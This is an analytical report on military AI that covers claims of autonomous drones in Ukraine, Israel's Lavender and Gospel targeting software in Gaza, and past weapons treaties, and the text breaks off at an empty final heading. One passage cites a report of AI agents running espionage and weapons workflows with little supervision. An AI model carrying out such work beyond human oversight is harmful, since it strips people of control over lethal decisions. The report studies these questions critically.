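Countermeasures cause much of the change. After Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 raid on Russian airfields, Russia repainted some of its aircraft and laid tyres on them. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that this could confuse software that identifies planes by comparing them with stored pictures. Developers respond by retraining their software on newer images. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to gather recordings of a new type of drone and then updates every sensor remotely. Engineers on either side can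 copy the other's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to keep their lead longer.

Foreign manufacturers have found the pace hard to match. Skydio, an American company, designed an older drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone failed against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing its successor.

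AI may now be speeding up the design work as well. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators are handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The CCW is very slow by comparison. A protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it, and at the 2024 rate Ukraine would approve about 93 more aircraft designs in that time. Rapid redesign doesn't make a rule much harder to write, because the definition of September 2026 depends on what a system can do and so can cover new drones as well as existing ones. Nobody in Geneva has proposed a list of forbidden models, which would be out of date before it applied to anyone. Rapid redesign does make a treaty much harder to verify, because an update can add or remove the relevant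 capability between inspections.

### Which drones choose their own targets?

People at the front use "autonomous" loosely. In early 2025 Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and Bondar found that Ukrainians often called any vehicle without a crew autonomous. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but people steered the machines remotely.

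Headlines add to the confusion. *Found it, hit it. Now without an operator*, an October 2026 report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, opens with a remark by someone delighted with the new software, who says the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square, even if the user can't see it. The remark describes target recognition, not the autonomous weapon described in the headline.

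In early 2026, the people whom Euromaidan Press interviewed mostly agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. They meant drones that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot, all in one package. Stepanenko had seen no sign of automatic decision-making. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" thought that nobody had made such a system reliable at scale. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces explained part of the difficulty: in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. (Merlin Hipp, whose company Lancelot Systems develops such software, was more optimistic and reported that his model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty.)

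One interviewee, "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for the National Guard, disagreed about whether the weapons existed. He believed that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected more use within eighteen months. Several later reports support him.

The earliest case came to light in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in the middle of that year and treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy supplies this technology and spoke at a press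 event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. If his account is true, Ukraine had already tried an autonomous weapon when Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield. Both accounts could be true if the test was secret or was not soon followed by others.

A second account comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister. He told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* adds that the weapon was not yet in mass production. Fedorov's account seems more reliable than the drone maker's boast because he had inside knowledge of the programme and his admission was awkward for a government that promises human approval.

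In the best-documented case, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and exploded, killing a student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

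The investigators relied on several clues of unequal strength:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. This shows that nobody could steer them in flight, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.
- They contained minicomputers made by Nvidia, the American chip company. Bondar called this "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Yet her own earlier study describes a reconnaissance drone in Ukrainian service that carries the same kind of computer and has a human operator.
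- The software was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials reported that the code showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise. This is much the strongest clue, because a drone with fixed coordinates has no use for a picture of a propane tank.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Officials showed Kramer and his colleagues the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of the code relies on statements by Ukrainian officials.

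Even if every detail is right, it is debatable whether this was an autonomous weapon. The definition that states agreed in September excludes a system if its planners have determined a "specific group of targets". Russia could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are such a group, so people chose the target and software only refined the aim. A critic could reply that the planners named a place and a kind of object, and the drone selected the target. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool". *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes it as having determined targets on its own. The three deaths don't show which description is right, because the drone crashed before it reached the tanks.

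The Hornet is harder to classify, and more important because there are so many of them. Janes's reference work describes a system for "the autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which sounds like an autonomous weapon. Axe describes AI on Ukrainian drones as terminal guidance that completes a strike when the operator loses contact, which would leave the choice of target to a person. Both descriptions could be accurate if the drone can work either way. If operators let the software find the target in only one strike out of twenty, 10,000 Hornets would still carry out 500 autonomous attacks in three months, which would be routine use.

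Tass, the Russian state news agency, quoted a security source in September as saying that most of the Ukrainian drones fly to their targets on pre-programmed routes, while operators control some of those sent against valuable targets. A drone on a pre-programmed route has no pilot, but a person may have picked its target days earlier, so this description does not establish whether the drones choose their own targets.

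Both armies routinely use terminal guidance, and each has very probably attacked with a few drones that selected the final target themselves. There is no good evidence yet that either has fielded autonomous weapons, though the Hornet could change that. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating within the next few years. If that happens, governments' lead time could run out before the expert group's new mandate ends in 2028.

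### Who does the counting

Almost everyone who describes these drones has an interest in how they are seen. Manufacturers want customers to think their software is advanced, and may describe terminal guidance as autonomy. Armies have a reason to understate autonomy, because admitting that no person chose a target would raise ethical and legal questions. Ukrainian officials who show Russian wreckage to journalists are also asking foreign governments for air defences, and a frightening Russian weapon helps their case. These biases make an admission like Fedorov's more informative than a sales pitch.

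Video from the front is a poor guide for other reasons. Units rarely publish their misses, so viewers can't tell from the footage that most ordinary FPV missions fail. The recordings also usually leave out the selection of the target, which is the moment that matters legally. A clip that begins with a box already around a truck does not show whether a pilot or a program put it there.

Neither government publishes the share of its strikes in which no person chose the target, though both could presumably calculate it from their own records. Outsiders can count launches and examine wreckage, but a strike that destroys the target usually destroys the drone's computer too.

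### Human approval

Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. Bondar found that this was also the practice in early 2025, when people decided whether to attack and operators could override the automated functions. With terminal guidance, a pilot approves the attack shortly before the strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and if the link has failed, the pilot may be unable to call it back during that time.

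The rule on human approval is less clear for the drones Ukraine tested in Crimea. Either the tests were exceptions, or the army counts the decision to launch as approval. Under the second reading, the rule would prohibit almost nothing, because a person decides to launch every autonomous weapon. Without a legal definition, Ukrainian commanders have little guidance on which reading applies.

Military pressure also works against the rule. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, so keeping a person involved would delay decisions, and he wondered how people could then keep pace with what the systems propose. He was talking mainly about command software, which he hopes will one day recommend actions at every level from a front-line unit to the high command. By October 2026, Zelensky was warning that AI might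 take over battlefield decisions within months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *A year until war without people?* (2026).

Russia is introducing its own command system, Svod, after trials in late 2025. Both governments say such software only offers options and a commander decides. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, thinks it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, also quotes her on cases where a person does have the final say: "Under time and pressure, commanders often do as AI suggests."

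## Evidence from Gaza: targets generated by software and approved by people

Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Israeli military has used decision-support software that proposes buildings and people to attack. Officers approved the strikes, and some of them have told journalists that approval was often a formality. The military denies this. Even if these officers are right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to the software.

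The war followed an attack in which Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Gaza's health authorities say the Israeli campaign has killed more than 73,000 Palestinians, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

### From a list to a strike

Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously and from the military's statements. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) combined such material with expert interviews and identified four tools. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza, and the other three helped find targets.

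The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, classifies buildings and other structures by use, from homes and businesses to military sites, and lists possible targets among them. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group on peace and security, reports that the system generated up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find about 50 a year.

Lavender is software that proposes people as targets. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a legal analysis of it in June 2026, explained how it works in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software combines data on Gaza's residents, including their phone locations, communications, payments and family ties. It starts from a few confirmed militants and calculates how closely everyone else resembles them. Each person gets a score from 1 to 100, and everyone above a threshold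 becomes a potential target.

Specialists call this method positive-unlabelled learning, because the software learns from confirmed examples of militants but not of civilians. The rest of the population is unlabelled and includes both civilians and unidentified militants. A high score means that a person's data resemble a militant's, as the data of a militant's cousin or the man who repairs his phone also could.

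People choose the threshold, and their choice has a large effect. A lower threshold catches more militants but also adds people who resemble them less closely, so the share of mistakes normally rises.

Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and signals when one of them seems to have come home. Officers interviewed for a 2026 documentary described a system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. According to Balmer, they claimed that the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, was enough to trigger an airstrike. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate for military decisions, especially because the war has badly damaged Gaza's communications network. A phone's position also doesn't show who is carrying it.

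None of these tools fires a weapon. An officer checks the proposed target, planners choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it will kill, and a commander decides whether to approve the strike. An aircraft, a gun crew or troops on the ground then carry it out.

### The limits that commanders set

Commanders, not the software, decided how many civilians a strike could kill. They set these limits in the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how soldiers may use force. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites alleged limits of 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. Officers needed approval from higher up to exceed them. American forces used similar cut-offs in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Sylvia notes that Western armies tolerated far fewer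 civilian deaths.

Suppose Lavender marks 100 men, each at home with six relatives. From the same list, a commander could approve none of the attacks under a limit of five civilians per strike but all of them under a limit of fifteen, in which case up to 600 relatives might die.

The rules and the tools still depended on each other. According to the officers, the army preferred to attack men in their homes, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. To do this, the army had to know who was at home, and Where's Daddy? tracked far more people than analysts could have watched.

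### What six officers said in 2024

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the main account of Lavender in April 2024. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said that the army depended almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, when it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That is roughly one in sixty of Gaza's about 2.2 million residents.

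The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, despite knowing that the software made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Officers did not have to check why it had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600). Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. If 10 per cent of the marks were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake.

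Both figures count people whom Lavender marked as possible targets, not strikes or deaths. Abraham does not report how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and describes checks before a bombing, so most people on the list may never have received even that check. The 3,700 include people Israel never attacked, but exclude the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly. These bystanders could easily outnumber the people on the list whom Israel killed by mistake.

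### The film and the later analyses

Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 article, later directed a documentary with Rachel Szor. Its title, *NAZA*, is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he cleared a bombing knowing that a family was going about its normal life, with the television on or a baby crying. The directors also say that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there.

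Some of the six officers may also be among the 24 soldiers, since the film's directors had already published some of its testimony in articles. All the witnesses are anonymous, and the same journalist worked on both projects. Still, 24 people are harder to dismiss than six, particularly since some of the 24 spoke with pride in their work.

The magazine returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 with Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). The article describes an exchange, first published in an Israeli newspaper, that took place about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said. By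 the thirty-fifth day, the army had reported attacking 15,000 targets.

Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap by producing targets quickly enough for the bombing that the government wanted, and that it made the campaign look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. He calls the campaign a genocide, a charge that the Israeli military rejects. His most useful point is that the law is applied to attacks one at a time, so each strike might pass legal scrutiny without anyone having to judge the campaign as a whole.

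It is less certain that the destruction depended on AI. At its reported maximum of 100 targets a day, the Gospel would have proposed 3,500 in 35 days, or 23 per cent of the 15,000. The others presumably came from older target lists, from Lavender and from the fighting. Netanyahu's remark is also consistent with either view, because a leader who doesn't care about targets might have ordered the bombing without them. GRIP concludes that it is impossible to say whether the destruction would have been smaller without AI.

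Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. Those laws require soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and Lavender's score between 1 and 100 is a measure of doubt. Choosing a threshold means deciding in advance how much doubt to ignore for everyone in Gaza. Human Rights Watch is more cautious because in 2024 it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence the officers consulted. It concluded that Israeli forces would be breaking the law if they acted on the software's recommendations without enough scrutiny and civilians came to harm.

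### The Israeli reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the film's allegations the day after its premiere. Its statement said that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes, and that nobody can verify whether the anonymous witnesses served in the roles they describe. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces a more detailed IDF reply from 1 October.

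| | Critics' account | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | list of people to attack, which officers treated like a human decision | database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets |
| Review | about 20 seconds before a strike | intelligence officers identify targets, professionals plan strikes, commanders decide |
| Civilian deaths | preset limits, such as 15 to 20 for a junior militant | no automatic authorisation for a fixed number |
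| After a strike | no damage assessment for junior militants | assessments led to reviews of hundreds of incidents |

The military's best argument is that intelligence officers see only the early stages of targeting. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know that a planner and a commander will look at it later. The military did show some restraint at the end of the process. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, from September 2026, reports that the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians unexpectedly appeared.

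But several of the military's points are about what its binding directives allowed, and soldiers can break or ignore a directive. The Jerusalem Post has reported that when the military sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths, it does not intend the formula to lead to automatic approval. The military can therefore truthfully deny automatic approval while still using numerical limits on civilian deaths. The denial does not settle the main disagreement, which is how far those limits replaced judgment.

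Abraham told Balmer that the expected number of civilian deaths was sometimes 500, but the military denied ever planning a strike with anything close to that number. Abraham also spoke of destroying entire villages or neighbourhoods, so he may have been counting several strikes together.

How much the military checked its strikes afterward is also disputed. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report on Ben Daniel's article, says that the military had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks. That is fewer than the "hundreds" in the official reply, though the two figures may cover different kinds of review. The same article alleges that whenever the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the army's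 records could not reveal Lavender's mistakes.

### Can both accounts be true?

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the military's and the officers' accounts can largely be reconciled. His April 2024 article *Expedient or Reckless?* points out that both sides agree that the software gathers intelligence and suggests people or places as targets, and that a person approves each strike. In his view, the military describes how the process is supposed to work, and the officers describe how people used it in the first weeks of the war.

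The military's supporters emphasise the later checks. Elliott cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the tools are used at a very preliminary stage. Lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the proposed targets in a target room, and sometimes send them back.

Elliott doubts that they had enough time. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates, generously, that ten military lawyers were on duty at any moment. Each would have had to handle a target about every 17 minutes (60 ÷ 3.6), around the clock, during a national trauma. That is far longer than 20 seconds, but still little time to examine the intelligence on a house and the likely harm to everyone inside.

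Cox, a former military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of targets, disputed this in a comment under the article. He wrote that a lawyer does not have to see every file, particularly in a large war. He also warned against trusting anonymous sources and argued that the technology could equally have helped the military obey the law. Cox is probably right that missing legal reviews do not prove a reckless policy. But if lawyers saw only some of the files, the earlier check by an intelligence officer, which reportedly took 20 seconds, becomes more important.

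Elliott's explanation seems the most plausible, though half of it rests on the officers' testimony. The military could test it by checking what share of Lavender's proposals reviewers rejected. If Lavender was wrong one time in ten and reviewers rejected almost nothing, they were not catching its mistakes.

### Drones over Gaza

There is much less evidence about autonomous weapons in Gaza than about the targeting software. New Scientist reported in 2021 that Israel had used a swarm of AI-guided drones there that May to find and attack militants. Drones in a swarm share information and divide the work. They can search an area without a pilot while a person still decides whether to attack. Public reports do not establish who or what made that decision in 2021.

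Since 2023 Gaza residents have described small quadcopters armed with guns or grenades, which may frighten people more than a distant aircraft does. Soldiers fly them by remote control while watching the target, so they are closer to Ukraine's ordinary FPV drones than to autonomous weapons.

Israel has weapons that can work autonomously. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the Harpy and the SkyStriker, both Israeli loitering munitions. The list is evidence of the weapons' capabilities, but it doesn't establish how Israel has used them in Gaza. There is no solid public evidence that Israel has attacked there with a weapon that chose its own target.

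### Why the Geneva definitions leave Lavender out

Fortune (2024) suggested that the Lavender revelations might encourage governments to negotiate a treaty. But the treaty under discussion in Geneva is about autonomous weapons, and an officer approved each strike in Gaza. Even Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is a data processing system, not an autonomous weapon.

The draft rules call for control and human judgment, but they apply only to weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Even a 20-second approval therefore puts a system outside the rules, whether or not the officer exercised judgment.

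If the army sent Lavender's list to armed drones without anyone approving the names, the software and drones together would be an autonomous weapon. According to the officers, the actual process often differed only in that someone quickly checked that the target was a man.

### Should a treaty cover decision support?

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave out the military use of AI that has probably done the most harm to civilians. Autonomous weapons have caused few documented deaths so far, while Lavender alone marked tens of thousands of people. Other armies are adopting similar tools. Human Rights Watch notes that US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, with Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran in 2026.

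An army could also easily avoid such a treaty by automating almost everything and employing someone to approve the results. People tend to trust a computer's suggestion, which researchers call automation bias, and they trust it more when they have no time to check it or cannot see how the software reached it. Stop Killer Robots argues that Lavender, like autonomous weapons, deprives people of meaningful control and reduces human beings to data.

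Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until governments have agreed on safeguards. One safeguard would limit the speed and scale of operations to what the people in charge can mentally handle. The organisation also argues that an army cannot excuse poor checks with time pressure that it created itself.

Opponents can reply that nobody knows where to draw the line. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses several such tools, reports that Israel has likened its system to a glorified Excel sheet. The comparison is self-serving, but a rule broad enough to cover Lavender might also cover an ordinary database of suspects or a map of rocket launch sites. Lavender differs from these mainly in how officers use the results, which outsiders cannot see.

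A stronger objection is that people, not software, made the decisions that killed most of the civilians. Sylvia blames any failures of accuracy or discrimination solely on human choices. Experts in international law and AI warfare likewise told +972 Magazine that the carnage resulted from concerted human decisions. A rule allowing up to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant would be just as deadly with a handwritten list, and the laws of war already apply to it. The objection is persuasive about the limits on civilian deaths but less so about the checks on targets, because officers with a handwritten list would have had far fewer names to review.

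Some defenders go further and argue that the software saves lives. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, summarises the general claim that faster data processing can reduce human error and limit harm to civilians, but finds reports from Gaza hard to reconcile with it. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender in particular. She argues that Israel had hostages to rescue and allies who wanted a short war, and that analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets by hand in a few weeks. In her view, the army would have flattened whole areas without Lavender.

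Her argument justifies using software to draw up a list, but not a 20-second check of the names on it. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 46 days (37,000 ÷ 800). They could have finished much sooner by checking only the people the army planned to attack. The alternative she describes is also hard to distinguish from what happened, since the United Nations found that the war had damaged or destroyed about 78 per cent of Gaza's buildings by July 2025.

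Diplomats have a practical reason to keep decision-support software separate from autonomous weapons. The CCW states spent years agreeing on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and widening it would reopen that agreement under the consensus rule. Governments can already discuss decision support elsewhere. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic of Lavender, wrote its call for a moratorium for those exchanges. It wants a separate treaty for autonomous weapons, so it is not relying on the CCW to deal with Lavender.

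A narrower change could close the loophole without covering every database. The treaty could keep its definition but treat a target as chosen by a person only if that person had enough time and information to reject it. An army could no longer escape the rules by having an officer approve a name every 20 seconds. Enforcing this would require records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target, and armies rarely show such records to outsiders.

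## Past weapons treaties: how long they took and whether any came before use

In October 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army was yet using routinely. This ban is the closest precedent for the talks on autonomous weapons because it was adopted under the same convention and the same consensus rule. It is also unusual, since most weapons treaties followed years or decades of use. The main possessors never joined three of the seven treaties compared here.

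### Seven treaties compared

The durations below run from the month governments began formal negotiations to the month each treaty entered into force. For the test ban, "use" means test explosions.

| Treaty | Danger recognised | Negotiation began | Signed | In force | Months | Already in use? | Main possessors joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 60 | yes | US, USSR and Britain, but not France or China |
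| Outer space | 1957 | Jul 1966 | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | 15 | no | yes |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 205 | yes | yes |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | Jan 1995 | Oct 1995 (adopted) | Jul 1998 | 42 | hardly | yes, the US in 2009 |
| Landmines | 1992 | Oct 1996 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 29 | yes | no |
| Cluster munitions | 1974 | Feb 2007 | Dec 2008 | Aug 2010 | 42 | yes | no |
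| Nuclear prohibition | 1945 | Mar 2017 | Sep 2017 | Jan 2021 | 46 | yes | no |

The median treaty took three and a half years. Governments usually took longer to start negotiating than to finish. They waited about nine years to start negotiations on lasers, 33 on cluster munitions and 72 on the nuclear prohibition. Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda for thirteen years without a negotiating mandate, which is longer than the wait for lasers but shorter than the other two.

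Much of the difference in negotiating time came from verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years partly because governments had to agree on how inspectors would enter factories and watch the destruction of stockpiles. The test ban talks stalled for almost five years, largely over inspections to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 the three negotiating governments left underground tests out of the treaty and finished the text in less than two weeks.

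The durations depend on the starting date. The landmine treaty took 29 months from the Ottawa conference of October 1996, but 73 months from February 1993, when France asked for a conference to tighten the CCW's existing rules on mines. The laser protocol took 42 months from the first real negotiation and almost twelve years from the first proposal. For chemical weapons, counting from the first large gas attack gives a start of 1915, but governments had tried to ban gas shells in 1899.

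Seven cases are also very few, and all are treaties that governments completed. In 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague finished a set of rules on air warfare that never became a treaty. The CCW states tried to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions and gave up in 2011. Failed efforts like these have no completion date, so a table of finished treaties leaves them out and makes negotiation look quicker and more reliable than it is.

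### Landmines: 29 months outside the CCW

The campaign to ban landmines first went through the CCW. In May 1996, after three years of difficult negotiations, its members adopted tighter rules on mines that fell well short of a ban. Canada announced at the same meeting that it would hold its own conference on a total ban, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2010).

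Fifty states and 24 observers came to Ottawa that October. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended the conference by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. The invitation set a deadline before there was a text. It also changed who took part, since governments that did not want a ban could stay away without stopping the others.

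Negotiators finished the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a summary by Cambodia's mine clearance agency, CMAC. The treaty needed forty ratifications and then a wait of five to six months before taking effect. The fortieth ratification came on 16 September 1998, according to the ratification dates in the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. The 29 months consist of 14 months from the invitation to signature, nine and a half to collect the ratifications, and five and a half of waiting.

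The landmine treaty entered into force very quickly for a treaty that needed forty ratifications. Canada's Library of Parliament says it was the fastest of any multilateral arms treaty, which is wrong if older treaties count. The test ban entered into force two months after signature and the Outer Space Treaty in less than nine, though they needed only three and five ratifications, respectively.

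The trade-off for this speed was that the United States, Russia and China did not join. In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, but the other governments refused. Under the CCW's consensus rule, that disagreement would probably have ended the negotiation or produced a treaty with the exception in it.

The treaty still achieved a great deal. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, over 55 million mines in all, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Even the large powers outside the treaty mostly avoided using anti-personnel mines for years, though Russia has since used them extensively in Ukraine.

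Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. CCW states failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo three months later. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, again without the United States, Russia or China.

### How the CCW banned blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

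The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. The experts included laser engineers, eye specialists and psychologists. At one meeting they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. Most participants in the last meeting favoured a new CCW protocol, but few governments were interested.

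The conference on landmines that France had requested offered a chance to raise lasers, but only because Sweden had pressed hard for a vague reference to "future Protocols" in the letter that 29 states sent to the United Nations. When a preparatory group discussed the wording of a ban in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one.

Two products then made the danger harder to dismiss. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and promised in a sales leaflet that it would injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officially for use against optical equipment, that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

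Human Rights Watch published a report on the American blinding laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year policy.

The chairman in Vienna set aside four half-day sessions for lasers. Including one earlier session in August 1994 and two in January 1995, the formal discussions took about three and a half days, assuming every session lasted half a day. The expert group on autonomous weapons has met for 97 days. The comparison leaves out the ICRC's expert meetings and a lot of private bargaining, but it suggests that the number of meeting days did not decide the outcome.

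Much of the argument was over the word "specifically". The American draft prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The American delegation said this included weapons that also had other purposes, while France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to settle the question in the text, which covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

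The protocol prohibits a rifle-mounted laser built to blind people using gun sights, even if it is also built to damage the sights. It does not prohibit accidental blinding, such as when a tank crew measures the distance to a truck with a laser rangefinder and the beam blinds the driver, but it requires armies to take all feasible precautions against this, including training.

The protocol bans the use and transfer of the weapons but not their production. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol also permits lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this doesn't permit firing one at a person using binoculars, because the beam would blind the person without damaging the binoculars, so the blinding would be deliberate. However, an army looking for a loophole could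 read the text differently.

Governments nevertheless went further than the text required. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser while the Vienna conference was still meeting, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998.

### Did the ban really come first?

The ICRC announced that the ban on blinding lasers was the first since 1868, when governments banned small exploding bullets, to outlaw a weapon before it was deployed. The statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), is broadly right about lasers, but two cases complicate it.

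Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. Doswald-Beck calls it the only blinding laser anyone had deployed. The protocol might not cover a dazzler, because it is meant to blind people temporarily, but a laser that dazzles at a long distance can cause permanent eye damage closer up.

The other case is from the 1991 Gulf War. An American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and was instantly blinded. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, according to Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *DISARMAMENT*, but an ordinary Iraqi rangefinder may have caused the injury. One soldier and a few ships do not amount to fielding, so governments acted in time. The ICRC believed the weapons were on the verge of large-scale production, so governments had little time to spare.

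### What made agreement possible

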